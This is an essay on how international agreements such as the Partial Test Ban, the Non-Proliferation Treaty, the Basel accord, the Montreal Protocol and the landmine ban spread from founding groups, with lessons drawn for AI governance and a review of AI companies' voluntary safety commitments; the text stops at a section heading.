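The AI agreements reached by December 2026 are far too few for a statistical study, and most are too recent for anyone to know whether they will last. They are also not independent, because the same few companies and governments appear in many of them, and one deal changes what the parties will accept in the next. A new White House policy could help or ruin several at once, whatever their format. The agreements' founders also chose participants with the likely outcome in mind, so a quick agreement among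 willing companies may show only that those companies already agreed.

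## Historical cases in which the strongest parties settled first

The four negotiations below illustrate how a first group can win over latecomers. In each, two or three powerful states settled important terms among themselves, and most of the world later accepted a version of them. Like the GATT, these agreements are famous partly because they spread.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union began talks on ending all nuclear tests in October 1958. Their motives included public fear of radioactive fallout and concern about new nuclear powers. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how President Kennedy's officials hoped a treaty would halt China's weapons programme or at least isolate Beijing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also quarrelling with China. According to the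 State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, the American negotiator Averell Harriman concluded that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign, so that China would be alone in refusing.

The talks stalled over underground tests, which are hard to tell apart from earthquakes. By the end of 1962 the Soviets were offering two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted eight to ten, though Kennedy was willing to consider five. When Harriman reached Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet offer. The negotiators then gave up on banning underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. They finished in ten days, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

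Before those ten days, the same three governments had failed to reach a deal for nearly five years. Washington suggested a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Moscow turned it down. Limiting the talks to a few powerful parties was therefore not enough. They succeeded once the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them and they had dropped the part of the deal they couldn't agree how to verify.

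Within a few years, 108 countries had signed. Most had no nuclear weapons, so they gave up almost nothing by signing. Each of the three founders accepted signatures, so East Germany could join through Moscow even though Washington did not recognise it. An AI treaty might need a similar arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

France and China never signed the treaty. The Soviet draft had named France as an original signatory, but Khrushchev agreed to drop it on the understanding that France should join later. If the founders had insisted on a French signature, there would have been no treaty. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The founders could accept this because they were far ahead and had also secured a right to withdraw. According to Timerbaev's *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), the United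 States wanted to be able to withdraw if a non-signatory tested a weapon. The Soviets did not want any wording that alluded to China, so the parties agreed to allow withdrawal in exceptional circumstances related to the treaty's subject.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising them an extensive programme of underground tests, which continued for three decades. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty also eased public pressure for a full ban by ending the most visible explosions. Negotiators did not complete a full ban until 1996, and it is still not in force.

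### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, showed that the test ban had not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. Two years later, American and Soviet diplomats began confidential talks in New York on a treaty to stop it. The Soviets were mainly concerned about West Germany, which might have gained a share in a proposed NATO nuclear force.

According to Timerbaev, who took part on the Soviet side, the two governments' representatives in Geneva had already tried out wordings on each other as nonbinding personal opinions. In September 1966 the foreign ministers agreed on the outline of a compromise. The treaty would forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons to individual states or groups of states, but would leave alone existing arrangements within alliances, including joint nuclear planning. The diplomats had almost finished the first two articles by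 Christmas.

The United States and the Soviet Union were the permanent co-chairs of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, and in August 1967 they gave it identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, argued that the world was already divided into countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them, and that the issue was whether to stop a bad situation from getting worse. The countries without nuclear weapons wanted something in return for accepting this inequality.

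| Subject | Joint draft, August 1967 | Final treaty, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Banned | Unchanged |
| Inspections | Left blank | Inspectors check civilian nuclear material in non-nuclear states |
| Civilian nuclear energy | States may develop it | States that can help others must cooperate in doing so |
| Disarmament | Mentioned in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith |
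| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, then a majority vote on extension |

States that came late to the bargain could add to it but could not renegotiate its core terms. Mexico supplied the model for the disarmament article, and Sweden strengthened it. The British minister Fred Mulley told the committee that proposals made there had largely shaped the revisions, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1968). But the superpowers removed Mexico's list of specific disarmament measures, and the Soviet Union rejected a Romanian proposal for concrete steps within five years.

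Everyone negotiated from the joint draft because it already existed and both superpowers supported it, which made it a focal point. Controlling the procedure also helped the superpowers. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* records that the Soviet co-chair, Alexei Roshchin, accepted that the committee could not endorse a treaty without unanimity but saw no difficulty in finding another way to report it to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The superpowers also set the number of ratifications required from other states at 40, although Mexico had wanted 60. The treaty took effect in March 1970.

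*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) divides the countries other than the superpowers into three groups. Some joined the nonproliferation treaty for what it offered. Others also needed a security guarantee or a threat. South Korea, for example, gave up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant after Washington threatened to cut off nuclear fuel and promised to keep its forces in the country. The rest would have had to give up so much to comply that the superpowers left them out and sometimes punished them.

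Verdier argues that the founders used this mixture because it let them give away less. Suppose nine states would each join for a benefit worth 1, and a tenth would need 5. A treaty that gave everyone 5 would require the founders to provide 50. A treaty that gave everyone 1, plus a side deal worth 4 for the tenth state, would require 14 and one extra negotiation. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman add in a 2015 article that the superpowers had to collude to coerce some states, but could do so only because most complied voluntarily.

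The founders also had to act on their own promises. Timerbaev reports that West German opponents of the treaty argued against hurrying before the superpowers had ratified it themselves. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, urged ratification partly to deprive them of this argument. West Germany, Italy and Japan still did not ratify until the mid-1970s.

France and China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, although its terms allowed them to join as recognised nuclear powers. France had said in 1968 that it would behave as if it had signed. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal.

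The disarmament promise that helped win over the non-nuclear states has caused disputes ever since. In 1995 these states agreed to remove the treaty's time limit in exchange for renewed promises from the nuclear powers, and so lost a way to put pressure on those powers. In May 2026, a conference to review the treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that criticism of the expansion of nuclear arsenals had already been removed from the last draft. The United States blamed Iran for the failure, while Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. Still, the treaty has 191 parties and remains in force after 56 years. There are nine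 nuclear powers today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared there would be by the 1970s.

### The Basel accord, 1987–88

A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress told regulators to make American banks hold more of it. The banks complained that foreign rivals with less capital, especially Japanese banks, would undercut them. The Basel Committee, where supervisors from the G10 group of rich countries meet, had discussed the problem for years without agreeing on a common minimum.

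In January 1987, American regulators and the Bank of England announced a joint standard for bank capital, with an implied threat that foreign banks would have to meet it to do business in New York and London. Most of the world's largest banks were by then Japanese, so Japan, which joined later, was stronger by size than one of the two founders. But Japanese banks depended more on access to New York and London than those cities depended on Japanese banks. Japan entered the talks within months and won a valuable concession that let banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital.

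The committee published a proposal for the whole group in December 1987, and the G10 central bank governors approved the final accord in July 1988. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Nearly every country with internationally active banks adopted it. The political economist Bryce Quillin counts more than 100 adopting countries by the late 1990s, although the accord had no enforcement mechanism and nobody had campaigned systematically to spread it.

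The usual account of the 1988 Basel Accord is that every regulator wanted safer banks but none wanted to put its own banks at a disadvantage by acting alone, so all of them gained from adopting a common standard. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue instead that American politicians wanted to solve a domestic problem by shifting some of the cost to foreign banks. They argue that other countries agreed only after the United States used its financial market power to stop them from keeping the existing arrangements.

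The timing supports Oatley and Nabors's account of how the accord began, since years of talks among equals had failed and the bilateral deal produced a result within a year. But a standard that begins as an imposition can spread because it is useful, and pressure explains much less about the dozens of countries that later adopted this one without being threatened. Quillin notes that regulators wanted to be seen enforcing it and that banks wanted to comply. Once the main financial centres used the 8% ratio, a bank that fell short of it probably looked unsafe to potential lenders.

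It was also a rather crude standard, because a loan to a shaky company required the same capital as a loan to a sound one. A bank could therefore take more risk for a higher return without holding more capital. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the accord made the financial system less stable and did not even make competition between banks equal. By 2001 the committee was proposing to match the requirements more closely to the real risks (Jackson, *Bank capital standards*, 2001). Japan's concession also turned out badly, because when share prices fell in the 1990s, Japanese banks' unrealised gains shrank, and so did their capital.

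### The US–China climate announcement, 2014

The Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets only for developed countries. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against signing any climate treaty that left developing countries without commitments, while China maintained that rich countries should act first because they had caused most of the problem. Each government could therefore cite the other's position to justify its own caution.

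American officials proposed a joint announcement in early 2014, and the two governments worked on it in private for most of the year. On 12 November, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping presented their climate targets in Beijing. The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended to reach peak carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. The promises were not legally binding, and neither formally depended on the other.

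The United States and China produced about two-fifths of the world's greenhouse gases, so after their joint climate announcement in November 2014, other governments could no longer excuse themselves by saying that the largest emitters were doing nothing. The announcement's formula for sharing responsibility "in light of different national circumstances" softened the old division between developed and developing countries, and negotiators used it in Lima a month later and again in the Paris Agreement of December 2015. By the end of the Paris conference, more than 180 countries had submitted plans.

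It is hard to know how many of them would have done so anyway. Governments had already agreed in 2013 to prepare national plans, and the EU had adopted its target three weeks before the Beijing announcement. Agreement between the United States and China was also not always enough. At Copenhagen in 2009, they settled a text with India, Brazil and South Africa in the last hours of the conference. Several states objected to how the deal had been made, and the full conference took note of it without adopting it. In 2014 the two governments acted a year before the deadline and left other countries to choose their own targets, so those countries had less to resent.

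The United States and China joined the Paris Agreement together in September 2016, which helped it reach its threshold of 55 parties accounting for 55% of global emissions. The agreement entered into force within eleven months of its adoption, whereas the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years. Syria and Nicaragua stayed out at first but joined in 2017.

The Paris Agreement achieved this broad participation at the expense of stronger commitments. China could keep increasing its emissions for up to fifteen years. The Obama administration needed an agreement it could join without Senate approval, so on the last day in Paris it insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence on developed countries' targets. Even if every country had kept its first pledge, the world would have been on course to warm by roughly 3°C, while the agreement aimed for well below 2°C. American membership also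 changed with the president. The United States withdrew in 2020, returned in 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026. No other country followed when it left in 2020, so the agreement survived the withdrawal of one of the two countries that had prepared the way for it.

### Applying the cases to AI

The four agreements differ in ways that affect how much they can teach about AI.

| Agreement | How others could check compliance | Who opened the way | Who held the capability |
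|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Detection from a distance | Three states | Governments |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspection of nuclear material | Two states | Governments |
| Basel accord | Bank accounts and national supervisors | Two states | Private banks |
| Climate announcement | National emissions reports | Two states | Mostly private firms |

Training an AI model releases nothing like fallout for distant sensors to detect, so the closest equivalent to the test ban's monitoring may be tracking chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would do this. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build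 it with present methods. Their agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, which is far more than Khrushchev would accept.

Better algorithms would be the counterpart of underground tests. Finke points out that AI would still advance under a cap on computing power, because developers could improve their methods and data. A deal that covered only computing power might be signed fairly quickly, but it would give developers a reason to put more effort into research that is harder to observe. Scher and colleagues would restrict that research too, relying partly on interviews and whistleblowers. The history of the test ban suggests leaving out restrictions on research if they would block an agreement, but also setting a date to return to them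 while public concern is still high.

As in the nuclear cases, two states lead in AI, but the others are much closer behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. France and China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than two decades, but a US–China agreement on AI would have to bring in the next most capable countries almost at once, or make it hard for them to obtain chips.

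Governments owned the nuclear weapons and could comply by giving orders to their own laboratories. AI is closer to banking, where private firms compete across borders and know more about their own risks than their regulators do. But bank supervisors in 1987 could examine a bank's books and revoke its licence, and few governments have comparable powers over AI developers. Leading AI firms may also press for rules that fit what they already do and burden their rivals, as foreign banks suspected the American banks of doing.

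Market power is also less likely to work on China than it was on Japan. Japanese banks could not easily replace New York and London, whereas Chinese developers have a huge market at home and a government determined to make its own chips. The Basel method looks more useful for bringing in third countries after the United States and China have settled something, because those countries depend on one or both of them for chips and models. The 2014 announcement is the better precedent for an agreement between the two. Opponents of slowing down in each country often argue that the other country will not slow down, and matching steps, perhaps arranged through the new Super Intelligence Dialogue, would weaken that argument. But each government would want evidence of the other's restraint, because a hidden training run could bring a much larger and quicker advantage than a few extra years of emissions.

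## Historical cases that began without a major party

Sometimes a powerful state refuses to negotiate, or the others don't want to wait for it. Each of the five agreements below began without at least one major party, and that party later joined in only two cases.

### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and aerosol cans and to clean electronics. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol set limits on CFCs and on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, but China and India stayed out. Neither was yet a large user. According to figures in the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), China consumed about an eighth as much as the United States in 1986, and India less than a hundredth. But the two countries had nearly 40% of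 the world's people, most of whom did not yet own a refrigerator.

The founders included a minimum participation clause so that no large producer risked making cuts alone. The treaty would take effect only when at least 11 parties with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it. By OECD consumption figures for 19 countries and the European Community, the United States and the Community together fell just short of two-thirds, so they also needed Japan or the Soviet Union. If either the United States or the Community had stayed out, almost everyone else would have had to ratify.

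The first targets were fairly modest, with a 50% cut in five CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on three halons. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. Members also agreed to stop buying the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and, under later amendments, to stop selling to them in 1993. They planned to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members, and to consider a ban on products made using CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. A non-member that kept to the treaty's limits could avoid the bans.

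South Korea felt this threat most. Its own factories supplied 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% a year later, and could probably have supplied all of them. But it also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and its main markets were members. It joined in February 1992, partly to avoid a ban on products made with CFCs. The following year, a panel of experts reported that nobody could detect the CFCs used to clean a circuit board. The ban would have been almost impossible to enforce, and the members dropped the idea.

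China and India wanted money, and at a meeting in London in June 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cover developing countries' extra costs through a fund of up to $240 million over three years, with a quarter coming from the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). The members had set aside $80 million of this for China and India if they joined. China announced during the meeting that it intended to join, and India's environment minister said a day later that she would urge her government to do the same. Some of the offers to the fund were conditional. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records Margaret Thatcher's promise of at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

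The dates in the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* give some idea of what motivated the other countries.

| Year | New ratifications | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29 | The founders ratified |
| 1989 | 22 | The treaty took effect |
| 1990 | 12 | Members stopped importing from outsiders and agreed on the fund |
| 1991 | 11 | China joined |
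| 1992 | 22 | South Korea and India joined |
| 1993 | 33 | Members stopped exporting to outsiders |

The OECD concludes that the fund was critical for China and India, and that once they had joined, the trade bans made membership worthwhile for almost every other country. Each new member left outsiders with fewer countries to trade with, so the penalty for staying out grew, as Nordhaus's model would predict. The peak in 1993 fits this account, though some governments may just have taken three years to ratify. UNEP's attendance list shows that about twenty developing countries, including Brazil, Nigeria and Thailand, were already members by the London meeting, although the OECD states that very few apart from Mexico had joined before then. The trade bans and the ten-year delay must therefore have had some appeal without the fund.

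Developing countries did not have to freeze their use of the main CFCs until 1999 or end it until 2010, so China and India could join without cutting back at once. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption almost doubled and India's nearly tripled, while the European Union's fell by 88%.

The agreement became stricter as it gained members, despite the supposed trade-off between the two. By 1992 the rich members had agreed to phase out the main CFCs by the end of 1995. The treaty made this easier by letting a meeting of the members tighten existing limits for everyone without a new round of ratifications. Substitutes were also cheaper than industry had predicted. DuPont, the largest American producer, had announced in 1986 that it could have alternatives on the market within about five years, given the right incentives. The founders controlled most of the CFC supply and were developing the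 substitutes, which put them in an unusually strong position.

### The Information Technology Agreement, 1996–97

China, not yet a WTO member, was also not among the founders of the Information Technology Agreement, which abolished tariffs on computers, semiconductors and telecommunications equipment. The founders, who included the United States, the European Union and Japan, accounted for "well over 80 per cent" of world trade in these products, according to the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996).

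The founders could not easily penalise outsiders. WTO rules generally require a member that cuts a tariff for one other member to cut it for all, so a country could keep its own tariffs and still sell computers to the founders duty-free. The founders therefore agreed to go ahead only if countries with about 90% of the trade had accepted by April 1997, which limited the free riders' share to about a tenth. This condition also gave countries still undecided in early 1997 a reason to sign, since the whole deal might have failed if they waited.

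Participants in the Information Technology Agreement (ITA) met the deadline. The WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration* (1997) put their share of world trade in information technology products at more than 92%. Developing countries received extra time for some products. According to the WTO's *The ITA Committee* (2017), the agreement covered 82 WTO members.

China joined in 2003, having promised to do so as part of the terms of entering the WTO in 2001. The founders therefore had a much larger inducement than their own agreement could offer. Chinese factories were also becoming large exporters of electronics and stood to gain from duty-free markets abroad.

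By the time the participants negotiated a longer list of products, China was too important to leave out. The talks stalled in 2013 over the items China wanted to exempt, and resumed after Obama and Xi settled the dispute at the same 2014 summit as their climate announcement. China submitted its commitments in October 2016, according to the Hinrich Foundation. India had joined the original agreement in 1997 but stayed out of the new one, complaining that the first had badly damaged its electronics industry, so latecomers that regret joining one agreement may be harder to recruit for the next.

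### The landmine ban, 1997

The United States, Russia and China have never joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. Supporters of a ban first tried a UN conference that worked by consensus, but it ended in May 1996 with only limited restrictions. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any government that wanted a total ban to return to Ottawa and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. A core group that included Austria, Norway and South Africa prepared the text, working with a coalition of campaign groups.

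The United States joined the final talks in Oslo in September 1997. It wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, a delay before parts of the ban took effect, and permission to keep the anti-personnel mines that protect its anti-tank mines. The conference could decide by a two-thirds majority, so it had no veto. The other governments refused because they thought one exception would invite many more. The United States withdrew its proposals, and 122 governments signed the treaty in December. It entered into force in March 1999, and more than 160 countries have joined.

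The members had little to offer the three absent powers. Landmines are cheap and easy to make, so members' refusal to sell them did not hurt a country with its own arms industry. Members helped one another clear mined land, but the United States was itself the largest donor to such work.

Countries outside the landmine ban still changed some of their behavior. Apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002, the United States used no anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 it gave up their use everywhere except Korea. China said in 2014 that it had fewer than five million mines left, whereas outside researchers had once estimated 110 million. *Landmine Monitor*, the campaigners' annual survey, has reported that legal trade in the weapon has virtually stopped and that only about a dozen countries still make it or reserve the right to, down from more than fifty.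 Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in a 2017 book that even the great powers outside the ban felt some pressure to meet the standard it had created.

It is difficult to tell how much of this the treaty caused. The United States had suspended exports in 1992 and had last used mines on a large scale in 1991, before the Ottawa talks began, and China may have been discarding old weapons of little use. Changes in American policy were also easy to reverse. Donald Trump lifted the 2014 limits in 2020, Joe Biden restored them in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine on an enormous scale since 2022. Annual casualties were above 6,000 again in 2024.

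Russia's conduct then led five members to withdraw. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave the required six months' notice in 2025, and all had left by late February 2026. All five border Russia, and their governments argued that they could not deny themselves a weapon that a likely invader was using freely. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty.

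The ban lasted more than two decades without the strongest military powers, but several members left when one of those powers, Russia, became a direct threat. A pacing agreement for AI could face the same strain much sooner, because an outsider that pulled ahead would alarm every member at once, whereas Russia mainly alarmed its neighbours.

### The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, 2007–12

China, India and Brazil did not take part in negotiating the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), although China was the main source of the counterfeit goods that worried the governments negotiating it. The United States, Japan, the European Union and eight other governments wanted tougher enforcement of copyrights and trademarks than they could get in the WTO or the World Intellectual Property Organization, where developing countries resisted. They announced their plan in 2007 and held eleven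 rounds of talks between 2008 and 2010. Other WTO members would be able to join afterwards.

The negotiators kept their drafts secret and released an official text only in April 2010, after several versions had leaked. China and India criticised the proposed agreement at the WTO that year. India was particularly concerned that customs officers would seize legal generic medicines on their way to poor countries. Neither country had any reason to join, because joining would have required them to spend more on protecting the property of mostly foreign companies and given them nothing in return.

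Opponents inside the first group defeated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA). The EU signed it in January 2012, and on the same day Kader Arif, the member of the European Parliament responsible for handling it, resigned from that role in protest over the negotiating process. Large demonstrations followed in Poland and Germany, mostly over fears of internet surveillance. In July the Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. ACTA needed six ratifications to take effect and got only one, from Japan.

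Negotiating in a small group made ACTA easier to write, but it didn't help with ratification. The EU counted as one negotiator, but it needed the consent of a parliament of over 700 members, who had seen little of the bargaining. Secrecy may have helped the diplomats make concessions, as Falkner suggests private negotiations do, but it also made people suspicious of provisions that the final text had softened or dropped. An AI agreement that needed legislation would face similar scrutiny, particularly if the companies it covered had helped write it in private.

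### The WTO investment agreement since 2017

India has not joined the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement. Seventy WTO members began discussing it in 2017, and 131 of the 166 members now support it. Under the agreement, they would publish their investment rules, simplify permits and help poorer members do the same. Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal, writing in SMN News' *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, describe it as modest by design and point out that India has already made many of the same reforms.

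The agreement would bind only the countries that joined, but its supporters want to add it to Annex 4 of the WTO's rules, a list of plurilateral agreements. Adding it requires a consensus of all WTO members, so India can block a deal that would place no obligations on it. At the 2024 ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi, India kept the proposal off the agenda (Comont 2026, *Are We One Step Away from a Ministerial Decision*). South Africa and Türkiye also objected around that time. The United States had not joined the agreement either, but did not appear to want to stop the others.

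By the next conference, in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, India was the only member still opposed. South Africa had dropped its objection, and Türkiye's minister received a standing ovation for doing the same. According to the WTO's *Members participating in Investment Facilitation for Development (IFD) Agreement*, 165 of its 166 members supported adding the agreement to its rules. India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, invoked Gandhi and spoke of the "courage to stand alone", as quoted in Business Standard's *India opposes China-led investment pact's inclusion in WTO framework* (2026).

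India's stated objections are that investment lies outside the WTO's mandate and that deals among some members undermine an organisation meant for all. It also has a bargaining reason to object. If other countries can make investment rules without India's consent, India can no longer ask for concessions on farm subsidies in exchange for it. According to a Delhi research group quoted by Nandi in *India backs investment facilitation objectives; says WTO not right forum*, India warns that such deals could push subjects like farm subsidies aside. The Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026) suggests that India may be seeking leverage in other disputes and wants to counter an agreement led by China. The argument about lost leverage is serious for any country that fears an exclusive group, but it is weaker here because 94 of the supporters are developing countries and the farm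 talks had already been deadlocked for almost two decades.

Supporters of the investment agreement have tried to go ahead without India. In *Members Participating in the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement*, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) described their declaration in Yaoundé as the start of the agreement's entry into force, but the WTO described only their determination to bring it into force. A separate group of 66 members with an agreement on electronic commerce adopted interim arrangements for applying it among themselves, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*. Bypassing the WTO's procedures did not end the dispute, and Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that by July four large members were questioning the arrangements, while China and Singapore defended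 them.

In September, India circulated principles for "guardrails" that might let it accept plurilateral agreements. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether India has really changed its position or is trying to look more conciliatory. WTO members would first have to turn the principles into safeguards, perhaps as part of a wider WTO reform that could take years.

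Some of the agreement's supporters then moved towards India's position. On 16 October, the group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries submitted a paper insisting that plurilateral deals stay within the WTO's mandate, which is one of India's main arguments. Forty of the group's members participate in the investment agreement, as Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out. Supporters have proposed adding the agreement to the WTO's rules twelve times, without success. They are weaker than their numbers suggest, because a government can sign a modest agreement without caring much whether it succeeds.

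### Why some absent parties joined

The table compares the five cases. "Terms" refers to the absent party's part in writing them.

| Agreement | Absent party | Penalties or payments | Power to block | Terms | Joined later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | China, India | Both | No | Little influence in 1987, a lot in 1990 | Yes |
| Information technology | China | Entry to the WTO depended on it | No | None in 1996 | Yes |
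| Landmine ban | United States, Russia, China | Neither | No | The US took part but changed little | No |
| ACTA | China, India, Brazil | Neither | No | None | No |
| WTO investment agreement | India | Aid, but only for participants | Yes | India chose not to take part | No |

The absent party joined in the two cases where the members could offer or withhold something it valued. Market access was part of the inducement in both, and money was decisive for China and India in the Montreal case. No major outsider joined where the members relied on the merits of the agreement or on others following their example. Poorer participants in the investment agreement can get technical help to implement it, and the European Investment Bank has offered up to €300 million for projects in some of these countries, but this does not address India's concerns about farm subsidies.

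The effect of blocking is harder to judge from a single case. India's veto has held up a popular agreement for more than two years. It also gives India something to bargain with, so India has less reason to join than it would if the others could proceed without it. But when the landmine campaigners escaped the UN's consensus rule and got the strong treaty they wanted, the three powers whose mines mattered most still did not join.

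Joining the negotiations also seems to matter little unless a party can change the result. American diplomats spent weeks in Oslo negotiating the landmine ban and left with nothing they needed. China and India had little to do with the original Montreal Protocol, but its members reopened it in 1990 and added the fund that the two countries had asked for. The founders could accept the fund because it did not weaken their own cuts, whereas an exception for Korea would have weakened the landmine ban itself. This suggests that founders should settle the rule they care about and let latecomers negotiate money, timetables and technical help.

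Five well-known cases can't establish any of this firmly, and the outsiders also differed in how much they stood to gain or lose by joining. China had a growing export industry to gain from free trade in computers, and cheaper substitutes soon made it easier to give up CFCs. The United States believed it needed mines to defend South Korea, and the members probably couldn't have imposed a trade penalty large enough to change its mind.

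The two successes also had powerful founders. The Montreal Protocol's members accounted for over 90% of the production and consumption of the chemicals by 1990, and the technology group's members accounted for more than 92% of trade before it cut any tariffs. Each agreement lacked a country that would later become important, but included all the countries that dominated the market at the time. A group of middle powers that began an AI agreement without the United States and China would be in nearly the opposite position, since those two countries have most of the computing power. To follow the Montreal example, the group would need to have something else that both countries wanted and could not easily get elsewhere.

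## The record of agreements among AI developers

The leading AI developers have made joint promises since July 2023, mostly at a government's request. Usually a first group signed and others joined later, so these promises are the nearest thing to a direct test of starting AI agreements with a small group.

| Arrangement | First group | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 7 companies, July 2023 | 8 in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 |
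| Frontier Model Forum | 4 companies, July 2023 | Amazon and Meta, May 2024 |
| Seoul commitments | 16 companies, May 2024 | 4 by February 2025 |
| White House Accord | 6 companies, September 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models before release to find weaknesses, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a thief could use to run the model. Nvidia, IBM, Salesforce and other companies joined in September under a slightly different text, which covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The July text covered only models more powerful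 than any then on the market, so it would have required nothing of a company that never reached the frontier.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed how well all 16 signatories had kept their commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point for each one if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%.

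| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 (7) | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 (8) | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum (6) | 74.4% |
| Non-members (10) | 40.7% |

Companies that joined later scored worse, but it is hard to say why. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, the same month as the first commitments. Its six members are the companies that signed that month, except Inflection, which scored only 37%. Signing early, belonging to the Forum and being a large developer of frontier models therefore nearly coincide, and 16 companies are too few to separate their effects. The Forum publishes technical guidance that may have helped its members comply. It may also have attracted companies that would have complied anyway.

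The commitments also suited some signatories badly. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, but a few of those hardly develop models. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they produced neither. A latecomer may have scored low partly because it joined an agreement written for a different kind of business.

Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, which limits their assessment of security, where a careful company might disclose little. More worryingly, they found that nobody had set up any means of monitoring the commitments. The scores also do not show how much the companies changed their behaviour. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which helps to advertise the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

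### The Seoul commitments

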